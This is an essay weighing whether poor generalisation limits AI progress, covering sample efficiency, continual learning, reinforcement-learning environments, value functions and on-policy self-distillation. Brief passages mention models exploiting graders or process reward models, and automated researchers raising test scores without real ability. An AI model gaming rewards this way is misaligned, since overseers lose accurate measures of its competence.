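Patel's calculation also assumes that two models with the same loss are equally skilled. Commenters on his essay objected that people are bad at predicting the next token, so loss is an odd way to compare models with them. Gwern thinks GPT-2, from 2019, was already better at it than people are. GPT-2 trained on about 40 gigabytes of text, or roughly 10 billion tokens. If he is right, models need at most about 50 times as much text as a person to match people at next-token prediction, the one task that the law measures. But GPT-2 was much worse than people at nearly everything else, so loss doesn't capture much of what people learn from their 200 million words.

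Loss is an unreliable guide to skill even among models. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives figures from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same pretraining loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but not the highest score. This is mainly because pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

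A small reduction in loss may also greatly improve a model's abilities. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recounts that the company's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results once the loss reached about 0.76, compared with about 0.91 for GPT-4. A much larger model might similarly reach a threshold beyond which it learns new skills from far fewer examples. Patel doesn't rule this out, because he calculates how much pretraining data a larger model would save at the same loss. He doesn't consider what the model could learn afterwards if it used the same data to reach a lower loss.

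### How much of the gap is an unfair comparison?

A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong argues that the gap is much smaller than it looks. It attributes the difference to people's prior knowledge, labs' habit of training small models on a lot of data, the brain's apparent use of an internal model of the world, and evolution. On this view, someone who learns to drive in 30 hours is drawing on nearly two decades of learning about objects, movement and other people.

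The best evidence that prior knowledge is important is a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues with a simple platform game. People normally finished the game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised objects such as ladders and keys so that players couldn't recognise them, people took over 20 minutes and explored almost at random. Most such changes had little effect on a reinforcement-learning agent tested on a smaller version of the game, because it had never relied on that knowledge.

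Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, accepts that 30 hours of teenage practice and years of Waymo data aren't comparable. But he doubts that prior knowledge fully explains the gap. If it did, a developer could give a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of games, videos and books, followed by 30 hours in a real car, and get a competent driver. He thinks somebody would have done this if any known algorithm could learn that way, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

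The essay's author agreed that a few ideas are still missing, but thought a much larger version of an existing algorithm had about a 60% chance of learning to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving. Nobody has tried this, and even the optimistic estimate assumes about 17,500 hours of driving, nearly 900 times the teenager's 20.

#### Sight and sound

Children also see, hear and touch things, which a count of words leaves out. The LessWrong essay estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second. At that rate, a child receives 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits in the 200 million seconds they are awake before age 12, about 15 times the information in a training set of 40 trillion tokens.

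Patel, by contrast, estimates that all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood is worth tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, at least 100 times less than a frontier training set. The disagreement is mostly about how far to compress the signal. Gwern considers the raw bit rate meaningless because most of what we see is repetitive, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen.

Blind people are evidence against this argument. Byrnes estimates that sight provides more than 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain, yet people who have been blind from birth are about as capable as anyone else except at tasks that require sight. Blindness would severely impair general intelligence if people relied on visual data the way models rely on their trillions of tokens.

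Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words and are just as intelligent. I find that less convincing, because signs are words too, and a deaf child among fluent signers may get as much language as a hearing child.

#### Evolution

Evolution may have done the equivalent of pretraining before we were born, but the results have to fit in the genome. Patel gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, but it has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four letters and needs only 2 bits, so the total is 0.75 gigabytes. A model with 5 trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 10 terabytes, over 13,000 times as much, and only part of the genome has anything to do with the brain.

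So the genome can't contain anything like a trained model's weights. But it could contain a good learning method, a rough layout for the brain, and drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity. Patel draws the same conclusion, and the LessWrong essay concedes that "evolution" doesn't explain the difference unless one can say what was inherited. If the main inheritance is a learning method, then people really are more efficient learners, and the comparison with models is fairer than it looked.

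### Does imagined practice count?

EfficientZero, a game-playing system, is sometimes cited as proof that machines can already learn as quickly as people. It learns a model of a game and uses it to try out moves before making them. Patel says the system will probably beat a novice if each gets two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. A later version, EfficientZero V2, had a median score 1.29 times the human level across 26 games, although people still beat it on 11 of them. In Private Eye, which requires long exploration between rewards, it scored 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for a person.

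Two hours of play is about 100,000 steps, but EfficientZero simulates dozens of possible continuations at each step. If it simulates 50, and each counts as much as a real step, its two hours become about 100 hours of practice, and the person learns far more efficiently. But the person also has years of earlier experience that EfficientZero lacks, and counting those years makes EfficientZero look more efficient again.

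Byrnes thinks imagined practice should count when we compare machines with people. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which played 40 million games against itself. He would still consider the 40 million important even if AlphaZero had learned the rules from 100 games with a real simulator and imagined the rest. People imagine things too, but someone who replays a chess game in their head isn't paying attention to much else. The hours in a person's lifetime therefore already include their imagined practice, while a machine's imagined games have to be added to its real ones. He also rejects the suggestion that people might unconsciously imagine far more experience than they are aware of.

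For a company with very little real data, however, imagined practice is nearly free and only the two hours of real play matter, as Byrnes also grants. EfficientZero therefore shows that machines can get by with little real experience in a simple game, but it is weaker evidence about whether they learn as the brain does. A workplace is also much harder to model than an Atari game.

### Learning in the weights and learning in context

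All the large ratios so far are for training, but in-context learning needs far less data. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes how models can pick up a new notation, a writing style or the conventions of a code base from a few examples, often about as efficiently as a person. When its reasoning was preserved between moves, GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than a typical person.

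In that sense models can already be as sample-efficient as people, but only after pretraining on trillions of tokens. An adult who learns a new card game in five minutes also relies on what they learned growing up. Unlike the adult, though, the model has to be taught the game again the next day.

Memory is one reason why labs can't simply keep the session going. To refer back to earlier text, a model stores a set of numbers for every token it has read. Patel works out the cost for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Each token in context takes up 320 kilobytes. In training, by contrast, 15 trillion tokens had to share 70 billion weights of 16 bits each:

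$$\frac{70\times10^{9}\times16\ \text{bits}}{15\times10^{12}\ \text{tokens}}\approx0.075\ \text{bits per token}$$

The model therefore uses about 35 million times as much storage for a token in context as for a token in training. Most of the 320 kilobytes stored for a token in context can't be new information, since the token itself carries only a few bits. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how much more the model learns from a token in context.

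Someone who takes in 2,000 words an hour will take in about 2 million in six months of full-time work. At 320 kilobytes per word, a model would need about 650 gigabytes to hold them in context, nearly five times the size of its weights, and it would need that much again for every other user with a different job. Newer designs compress this memory but may lose details.

People seem to manage with far less detail than models. NVIDIA observes that years after a first lecture on machine learning, a student may have forgotten the lecturer's first word but kept the intuition. A model with the whole lecture in context has every word, but more context doesn't always help. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an experiment in which models learned Manchu in context, then largely lost it when they were given Kalamang, another language with few written sources.

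Moving such lessons into the weights would solve the storage problem but bring back the need for large amounts of data. Patel's example is the code editor Cursor, which keeps training its suggestion model on what users accept. The model gets over 400 million requests a day, all of which train it to do the same thing. A new colleague might learn plenty from a single user's session, but nobody has yet shipped a model that learns separate lessons from each user through this kind of training.

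## Is poor generalisation the main bottleneck?

The main bottleneck is the limit whose removal would help most, so it depends on what the models are meant to achieve. Sutskever wants a machine that learns the way a person does, and for that goal his diagnosis of poor generalisation is close to true by definition. Someone who wants AI to take over office work might gain more from changing how offices operate than from better generalisation. Automating AI research may need less general ability than either goal, because labs can train models on that work in-house.

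Suppose AI can do 40% of the tasks in a country's offices, and firms hand over a quarter of those. (The numbers are invented.)

| Situation | Tasks AI can do | Share of those handed over | Office work done by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Same models, fully willing firms | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Perfect models, firms unchanged | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Perfect models, firms respond | 100% | 60% | 60% |

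Much of the disagreement about AI's economic effects is about how firms would respond to a better model. The models are the bottleneck if firms would hand over 60% of their work to a model that could do all of it. But if firms would stay as they are however good the models got, changing the firms would gain more than perfecting the models.

### The student who practised for 10,000 hours

Sutskever made his case in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests while their economic effect lagged far behind. For example, a coding model might introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when told about the second.

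He suspects that labs' choice of training tasks is partly to blame. In pretraining they used all the text they could get, but in reinforcement learning they have to choose which environments to build, and he thinks they take inspiration from the tests on which others will judge the model. This would do little harm if the training also improved the model's other work. If it doesn't, the model scores well on the tests but does disappointing work elsewhere.

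He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and masters every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career. He argues that models are like the first student but with even more practice, because labs collect every problem they can find and then generate variations.

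The analogy shows that a high score is weaker evidence of general ability when more practice went into it. It doesn't show that long practice damages general ability, because the student with 100 hours probably had more talent to begin with. A lab could also reply that its model can practise for 10,000 hours in every subject, which no student can do.

Sutskever has a better argument, which is that people learn to program quickly and dependably even though their ancestors never needed to. Evolution may have given people a head start in seeing and moving, which their ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years, but he takes the example of programming as a sign that people have a better general learning method than models do. One objection is that programming draws on older abilities such as language and planning, so evolution may have helped there too.

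He predicted that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", and that a system able to learn like a person was 5 to 20 years away. He also thought companies could earn enormous revenue after their methods had stalled, so high revenue would not prove him wrong.

Progress has not stalled so far. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #189*, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics in October 2026, using an average of about three hours of computing per problem. This is strong evidence against an early stall, though Sutskever never gave a date for one. It is much weaker evidence against his claim about generalisation, because mathematics is where a heavily practised student should excel.

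He seems to hold the same view today. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* reports that he said in July that his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), works on overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions. His alternative has not been publicly tested. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) raised the prospect of a release in August, but Singh's October article, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, describes the company's funding and goal without mentioning a product.

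### Why teach a model to use Excel?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) bases his moderately bearish short-term view on what labs spend money on. They pay for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this is wasted effort if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, human-level AI is not close, since people don't have to rehearse every program they might need before they start work.

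Patel recalls a dinner where a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel thinks the researcher missed why people are useful. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody would build a separate training process for every such task in every laboratory.

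Patel's dilemma leaves out the possibility that a lab expects models to learn on the job within a few years but wants something to sell until then. Teaching a model a skill once and then copying the model is also more efficient than having each copy learn the skill separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company. The skills labs teach their models may therefore reflect what customers will pay for, rather than what researchers expect.

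He also considers the possibility that labs only need to automate AI research, and that the automated researchers could then work out how to learn from experience. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century.

That argument became weaker when Alpöge used a model that doesn't learn like a child to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved since 1859. But a computer can check a proof of any length. The first version of this one ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. No program can verify that a new learning method will still work after six months in an office, so researchers working on such methods, human or automated, would get much slower feedback.

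Patel also wrote that models were becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predict but more useful at the rate sceptics predict. Mowshowitz gives a recent example in *AI #197*, though it is only one user's opinion of one model. He found GPT-6.2 Astra highly intelligent but a step back in many forms of usefulness, and he still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5.

Patel's position has changed little. In his June 2026 essays, he still treated learning on the job as the next big breakthrough and models' need for data as their central weakness.

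### Models that stop learning

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they object that a language model's weights never change during use. They don't oppose pretraining, and Javed says a lab can do as much of it as it likes if learning continues afterwards.

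Their reason is what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, if only because it contains many other minds. An agent can therefore hold only a rough approximation of the world, and has to keep adjusting that approximation to the part of the world it is in. A bigger model would start with a better approximation but would still need to adjust it.

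Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, as the brain replaces a method that had worked for decades.

The same hypothesis leads Sutton to call synthetic data "a big mistake", because a program that generates training data is far simpler than the world and can't reproduce what goes on in people's minds. Javed adds that people still have to judge which synthetic data are good. If a lab wanted a drone to navigate by echolocation, experts would first have to work out what its training data should look like, unless the drone could learn from its own flights.

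The interviewer pointed out that some self-driving car companies had trained successfully in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to build those simulators and keep correcting them after watching cars on real roads. He thereby conceded that simulation works if enough people maintain it, so his objection is weaker if models can do the engineers' work.

EfficientZero, a system that plays Atari games, learns a model of its world and then plans with it. This contradicts Sutton's further claim that nobody in the field has built such a system. Javed makes the more defensible claim that no system learns and plans with abstractions it has discovered for itself, in the way that elite athletes develop private terms for particular movements.

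Labs can't simply let a trained model keep learning, because changing all of its weights after each new experience damages what it learned earlier, as Tsiokos saw in his small networks. Sutton and Javed consider this a fixable fault of current algorithms.

According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, many researchers see the lack of continual learning as a big obstacle to general-purpose AI, perhaps the biggest. The article also notes that fixed weights have an advantage, because malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist if it learned from every user's feedback.

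### Skills that nobody has recorded

In the May essay *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that models can't become good at most things without practice, and that the practice data don't exist. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed expects that automated researchers confined to a data centre would raise their test scores without gaining the abilities the tests were meant to measure.

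He considers programming a lucky exception, because the code on the internet is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Training on these is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. GitHub holds a vast archive of programs, but no similar archive exists for closing a funding round. Reed gives the example of the card game Dominion, which Claude can write about persuasively but isn't great at playing.

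If he is right, even a large improvement in sample efficiency would not help, because the model would have no examples to learn from.

However, the amount of relevant data is rarely zero. A founder closing her first funding round has never practised it either, but she has negotiated over other things and read about funding rounds, and she learns more in her first few meetings. A model that generalised as well as she does could also start from related experience. Missing practice data are therefore a much bigger problem for a learner that generalises poorly, so Reed's diagnosis is partly a consequence of Sutskever's. Reed's argument is stronger for superhuman skill, his actual subject, because starting as well as a novice isn't enough for a model to surpass the best negotiators.

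Reed doubts that simulations can fill the gap. By his account, software maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing faults in real software. Some information also doesn't exist until people act, so even a perfect simulator couldn't copy it. For example, nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until someone offers it to them.

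He predicts that superhuman ability in most fields outside programming will come only from putting models to work in the economy and collecting the results. Patel expects something similar. He thinks many copies of a model will learn in different jobs and pool what they learn, but that the millionth copy would add little.

Reed wrote before models mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games and before Claude Fable 5.2 improved at robot tasks it had not been explicitly trained on. Both results suggest that models can become good at some tasks without training on those exact tasks, though outsiders can't rule out training on similar ones.

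### The bet on many environments

Developers hope that a model that practises enough different tasks will become good at tasks in general. Reed, who finds the analogy weak, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended this hope to Patel by comparing today's reinforcement learning with pretraining in the days of GPT-2. GPT-2 learned from varied web text and could attempt tasks that nobody had trained it to do. Reinforcement learning might have a similar effect once the environments are varied enough.

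Training on more environments could plausibly improve generalisation. With ten environments, the easiest thing for a model to learn may be ten separate tricks. With 100,000, a general method such as checking one's assumptions earns rewards in nearly all of them, while each trick earns rewards in only a few. But this could fail if the environments share features that real work lacks, such as a clear endpoint and automatic marking. The model might then learn a method that works across the environments but doesn't help with real work.

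Another concern is how much work it takes to build environments. Mechanize, a company that builds them, describes one engineer spending a week on a single failure in a frontier model. Reed quotes the researcher Zhengdong Wang, who remembers getting whole bundles of abilities from each increase in scale, whereas "now we put in the work to unlock each one". If that continues, the bet amounts to covering the economy task by task. The experiment in which practice on chat requests improved mathematics suggests that gains in one field can still carry over to another, though pretraining had already covered both fields.

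In-context learning would have to supply whatever is specific to a particular job, and Patel doubted in June 2025 that it could. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student only written notes. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz replies that the notes can run to a million tokens, that the student can have tools, and that the teacher can bring back the same student in the same state as often as necessary. When Patel complains that a model picks up his writing style during a session and then forgets it, Mowshowitz suggests giving it a collection of past examples at the start. This should work well for anything that examples and instructions can convey, so it suits writing style better than playing the saxophone.

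Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose response Mowshowitz also quotes, denies that models lack some special ingredient. He thinks people learn on the job much as reinforcement learning does, by noticing how an attempt went and adjusting. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each update, but these are differences of degree, and models were improving on both. On this view, poor generalisation could be the main bottleneck and still be overcome by steady work on current methods.

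Among the optimists, Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken made a testable forecast. They told Patel in 2025 that by the end of 2026 an AI could do a user's taxes on request. It would search the user's email and shopping accounts for receipts, write to people for missing invoices, ask the user about doubtful expenses and file the form. Patel put the chance of something similar by 2028 at 50%.

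With less than a month left, the predictions look slightly too optimistic. OpenAI said in September that GPT-6 Astra could fill out tax returns, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. But filling in a form is the easy part if someone else has collected the documents, and Claude Fable 5.1 still failed to finish most of the long computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

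### Organisations that are slow to change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect models to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will determine how quickly AI's effects follow. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They don't regard such delays as fixed, and ask how regulators could make testing faster.

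Patel's December essay calls slow adoption an excuse, or "cope". He quotes Byrnes's observation that skilled, enterprising immigrants join an economy immediately. An AI with the same abilities should fit in even more easily, because it could read all of a company's messages in minutes, and the company could copy one that worked well. Patel concludes that firms don't use models more widely because the models aren't good enough.

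But immigrants fit into arrangements that already exist for people. A firm knows what an employee is allowed to see, who she reports to and who is liable for her mistakes. In *AI #193*, Mowshowitz relays an account of a large European logistics company that said German works councils prevented it from using AI, though they don't stop such a company from hiring people. He also quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who occasionally meets firms among the 100 largest in America that use no coding agents at all. Coding is one of the things models do best, so poor generalisation is unlikely to explain why these firms don't use them. These anecdotes don't show how much of the economy such obstacles hold back.

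Small businesses are a better test because they have less bureaucracy. Patel worked hard to get models to help with his podcast, and in June 2025 he rated them five out of ten at short, self-contained language tasks. He didn't need a works council's approval, so the limit must have been the models or his tools. Greenblatt thought that simple extra training would have solved the problem, but that nobody offered it in an easy-to-use form. If so, Patel lacked a suitable product, and no new scientific idea was needed.

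Kapoor and colleagues still think capability matters. They see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones, which resembles what Sutskever described. In their test, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by frontier agents. Reviewers also reject many papers written by people, so a comparison with human authors would make the result more informative.

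Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their emphasis more than their view. They now call AI transformative, but their April 2025 essay for the Knight Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, had already compared it with electricity and the internet. They now plan regular tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research.

### One slide, several diagnoses

These diagnoses overlap considerably. Suppose a model working in the biologist's laboratory mistakes a speck of dye on a slide for a macrophage. Sutskever would ask why its experience with millions of other images didn't prevent the mistake. Patel would want it to learn from a colleague's brief correction, without a training programme, and Sutton would want it to remember the correction next week. All three want the model to get more lasting benefit from each experience. Sutskever describes his ideal system as a superintelligent 15-year-old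 who knows little but can learn any job, which is close to what Sutton and Javed want to build.

Generalising and remembering are separate abilities. A model that reads microscope slides for a laboratory could store every correction permanently and still misread the next slide because the dye was a slightly different colour. Another could apply a correction to new slides at once but forget it when the session ended. Better generalisation alone would be more useful than continual learning alone, which would give the laboratory a model with a long list of exceptions, whereas a model that generalised well would need only a few well-chosen corrections repeated at the start of each session.

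Reed would point out that the laboratory's slides were not in any training set, so the model had to start work there before it could learn about them. Patel agrees but would expect a good learner to need only a few slides. Kapoor and colleagues might ask who has to approve the model's verdicts before a doctor can act on them, and how long approval takes. Better learning would not remove the need for approval, although a more dependable model might get its verdicts approved faster.

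Sutton and the developers disagree more directly about the value of simulations. If Sutton is right that synthetic worlds are always too small, practising in more of them will not prepare a model for the real one. Developers can accept that every simulation is wrong and still hope that the errors differ between simulations, so that a model learns only methods that work in all of them. If a model succeeded in many real workplaces without further training in any of them, that would support the developers.

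### The answer for each goal

Poor generalisation is the best candidate for the main bottleneck to matching human learning, with models' inability to retain new lessons a close second. The remaining disagreement is whether labs need a new idea or can close the gap by improving their current methods.

For office work, a lack of learning on the job can't be the whole explanation, because models still fail at short tasks. Greenblatt observed in 2025 that they couldn't match software engineers given three hours, and few people learn much about a new job in that time. As of October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. But employees bring months of knowledge about their company to a three-hour task, so a fairer test would compare models with skilled newcomers on their first day. If the newcomers did much better, the models would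 lack general skill or judgement. If both did equally well at first but the people pulled ahead over the following months, Patel and Sutton would be right that office work requires learning on the job.

Patel suggests another reason models earn less than their scores imply. The best people in a profession often produce a disproportionate share of its value, so a model that matches the median worker may be worth much less than it seems. If so, models would need a higher level of skill for some jobs, which more practice might supply.

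Poor generalisation looks like less of a bottleneck for AI research, which consists largely of code and experiments, and labs have plenty of both. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic warned investors in November that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Companies use such filings to warn of things that may never happen, but the warning would make little sense if models were useless outside their training tasks. The rejected papers suggest that judgement about open-ended questions is the harder part of the research.

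The answer depends largely on whether automated research would remove the other limits. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, argued in 2025 that once models were superhuman programmers, research would speed up enough to solve problems such as continual learning within the same year. Reed replies that researchers in a data centre couldn't tell which learning method was best without testing the methods on a wide range of real problems.

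The past year has not settled this question. In late November 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a cofounder of Mechanize. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at around 20%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year, and Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

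Erdil also expects that by next year AIs will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online shop with a huge and varied catalogue. Beating these games would be much better evidence of generalisation than performance on the ARC-AGI-3 games, particularly for obscure titles released after the model's training ended.

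## What remedies are proposed, and do experts agree on any?

Labs can try several remedies at once without first settling which diagnosis is right. Most of the proposals change how a model is trained after pretraining, or how much it retains from that training. A few would instead improve the base model or rely on AI to find a new method.

### More environments, and more varied ones

The labs' main remedy for poor generalisation is to train models on more tasks of more kinds. Patel describes this as a bet on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments.

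Its supporters also argue that wasting data in training hardly matters if the finished model learns quickly within a session, because a lab pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. New employees often take six months to become productive. If a context window could hold six months of experience, the model's weights might never have to change after release.

Patel sees a hint that such training won't generalise far enough. Amodei told him that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when users give it long ones. If practice on short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones, Patel asks, how could practice on office tasks prepare a model to build a company? He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, because a model can struggle with longer inputs than it trained on without being bad at planning.

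Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* provides some indirect evidence. Progress on other measures sped up at about the time labs adopted reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning, but an index built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark kept rising in a straight line. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If so, the gains did not generalise even to a similar task, since WeirdML is still a programming test. But this is only one benchmark.

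The choice of environments may matter more than their number. Pang and Wang's digit-puzzle model did not improve with more programs of the same kind, but it did better after training on problems with a single right answer, where guessing rarely works.

Labs also want to train on longer tasks. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (Interconnects, 2025), Nathan Lambert put typical training attempts at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens and the proposed next generation at 1 million to 100 million. He was slightly pessimistic about this approach because a lab can run far fewer attempts if feedback takes hours or days, and rarer rewards leave more room for a model to exploit the grader in ways that are hard to spot.

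He suspected that OpenAI had trained Deep Research, which writes long reports from web searches, mainly on the shorter tasks that make up such a report, and then relied on prompting and longer running times to produce full reports. This is plausible, since modest improvements to each step can make a long chain of steps far more likely to succeed.

### A better starting point for practice

Reinforcement learning can't teach a model much about problems it almost never solves, so labs first train it on worked examples, during mid-training. If this raises the pass rate from 1% to 10%, the share of groups of eight attempts that GRPO can learn from rises from about 8% to 57%.

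Zengzhi Wang and colleagues tried this in *OctoThinker* (2025) with Llama models, which had gained less from reinforcement learning than Alibaba's Qwen models. They trained the Llama models on 200 billion more tokens, including a lot of mathematics, and then on another 20 billion that included worked reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the models largely caught up with Qwen models of similar size. *Select and Improve* found a sharper effect. Its model improved on multi-part problems only if it had already seen two-part examples.

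Few experts oppose mid-training, but it does little for generalisation. Someone has to find or write the examples, so models stay weak in fields without good ones. Lambert thinks carefully prepared first attempts would also help with very long tasks, as they did for OpenAI's o1, but he isn't sure they would be enough for large-scale reinforcement learning to take over.

### Credit for the step that mattered

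Instead of giving every token in an attempt the same credit, as GRPO does, a lab can use a value function, which estimates the chance of success partway through. The change in that estimate during a step shows how much the step helped:

$$\delta_t=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

$V(s_t)$ is the estimated chance of success before step *t*, and at the end the actual reward replaces the estimate. The credits for an attempt add up to its reward minus the first estimate, so a value function mainly changes how credit is divided among the steps.

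Seven of the eight attempts to count the multiples of 3 or 5 added 333 and 200 correctly, and the three that then subtracted 66 got the right answer.

| Step | Chance of success before | Chance after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 333 and 200 | 0.38 | 0.43 | +0.05 |
| Subtracting 66 | 0.43 | 1 | +0.57 |
| Stopping without subtracting | 0.43 | 0 | −0.43 |
| Making a division error | 0.38 | 0 | −0.38 |

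With these credits, the four attempts that stopped too early are no longer penalised for their correct addition, as they were under GRPO.

Sutskever, in his interview with Patel, compares using a value function to noticing a lost piece in chess, where a player can tell that something went wrong before the game ends. Similarly, a model that gives up on an approach after a thousand steps could learn at once to avoid it. He expects labs to use value functions if they don't already, but says that a model can learn the same things without one, only more slowly. So he sees value functions as a remedy for slow learning, and poor generalisation as a separate and more fundamental fault.

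Good estimates are hard to get. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 lists step-level rewards among the company's unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek had used a process reward model, a second network that scores each step of a solution. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. They also found it hard to tell whether a step was right, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labels were too expensive to scale. The model being trained could also learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, and retraining the scorer took more compute and complicated the process.

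Patel added that a model often follows a wrong idea and then backtracks, so a bad step may still be part of a successful attempt. Sutskever replied that this view showed a lack of faith in deep learning.

A 2024 experiment suggests that poor estimates are a large part of the problem. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues found that learned value networks were barely better than chance at comparing possible next steps in mathematics problems. They replaced the networks' estimates by restarting the model several times from points within each solution and counting how often it succeeded. Training with these new estimates did better than the standard method and needed up to nine times fewer updates. But this method works only for tasks that a lab can restart partway through, which excludes tasks such as arguing a court case.

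Lambert observes that scaling up simpler methods won out over process reward models for mathematics and code. He questions whether the simpler methods will work at all when rewards are much rarer.

### Moving a session's lessons into the weights

On-policy self-distillation addresses a different fault: a model loses what it learned when a session ends. For example, an accountant might tell a model during a week of work together that her firm writes dates with the day first. The lab wants the model to retain this without rereading the week's conversation.

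First, the model attempts one of the firm's tasks without the week's context. In this role it is the student. Then the same model, this time with the context, reads the student's attempt and gives its own probability for each token. In this role it is the teacher, and it doesn't have to write a solution. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the process repeats with new attempts. For a task *x*, context *c* and token $y_t$, the training signal can take the form

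$$\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid c,\,x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

When the student reaches a date, it might give putting the month first a probability of 80%, compared with the teacher's 5%. The signal for that choice is −2.8. The signal for putting the day first, which has a probability of 20% for the student and 95% for the teacher, is +1.6. The two would agree on most ordinary words, where the signal is close to zero, so the update mostly changes the date format.

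Patel prefers this to reinforcement learning because it doesn't need a program to check the result and it gives feedback on every token. He also prefers it to training on the session's transcript, because people don't get better at a job by memorising every word spoken there. A small, targeted update should also do less damage to what the model already knows.

The method works poorly after an early mistake. If the student opens the accounts for the wrong year, everything it writes afterwards concerns the wrong accounts. The teacher would never have been in that position, so its feedback on the later tokens is of little use. Patel thinks trajectory-refined distillation can fix this by having the teacher rewrite the attempt from the mistake onwards and training the student on the corrected version. But the student then has to imitate text it didn't write, which on-policy training was supposed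 to avoid.

The teacher can also only pass on what it understood from the context. If the accountant was wrong about the date format, the student learns the same mistake.

Early results are encouraging. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), Hübotter and colleagues gave the teacher feedback such as error messages from failed programs. The method outperformed reinforcement learning from pass-or-fail rewards on science questions, tool use and competitive programming. On hard problems, it needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to have the same chance of finding a solution.

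Thinking Machines Lab tested a closely related method in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025). It trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and ordinary chat. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The lab then used the original model as the teacher on ordinary chat requests. Instruction-following recovered to 83%, and the score on the documents rose further, to 41%. So a model can, at least once, take in new material and recover most of the skill it lost, but it would have to do this repeatedly over a year in one job.

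### Learning from users

Patel expects such methods to let models learn from deployment by the end of 2027. He imagines a model that works with someone for a week and then gets a thumbs up or down. If the rating is good, the lab distils what the model learned that week into the base model. The model would then get better at tasks slightly outside its original training, which would prepare it for tasks slightly further out. Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of a lab's compute goes to serving users, and that compute currently does almost nothing to improve the model.

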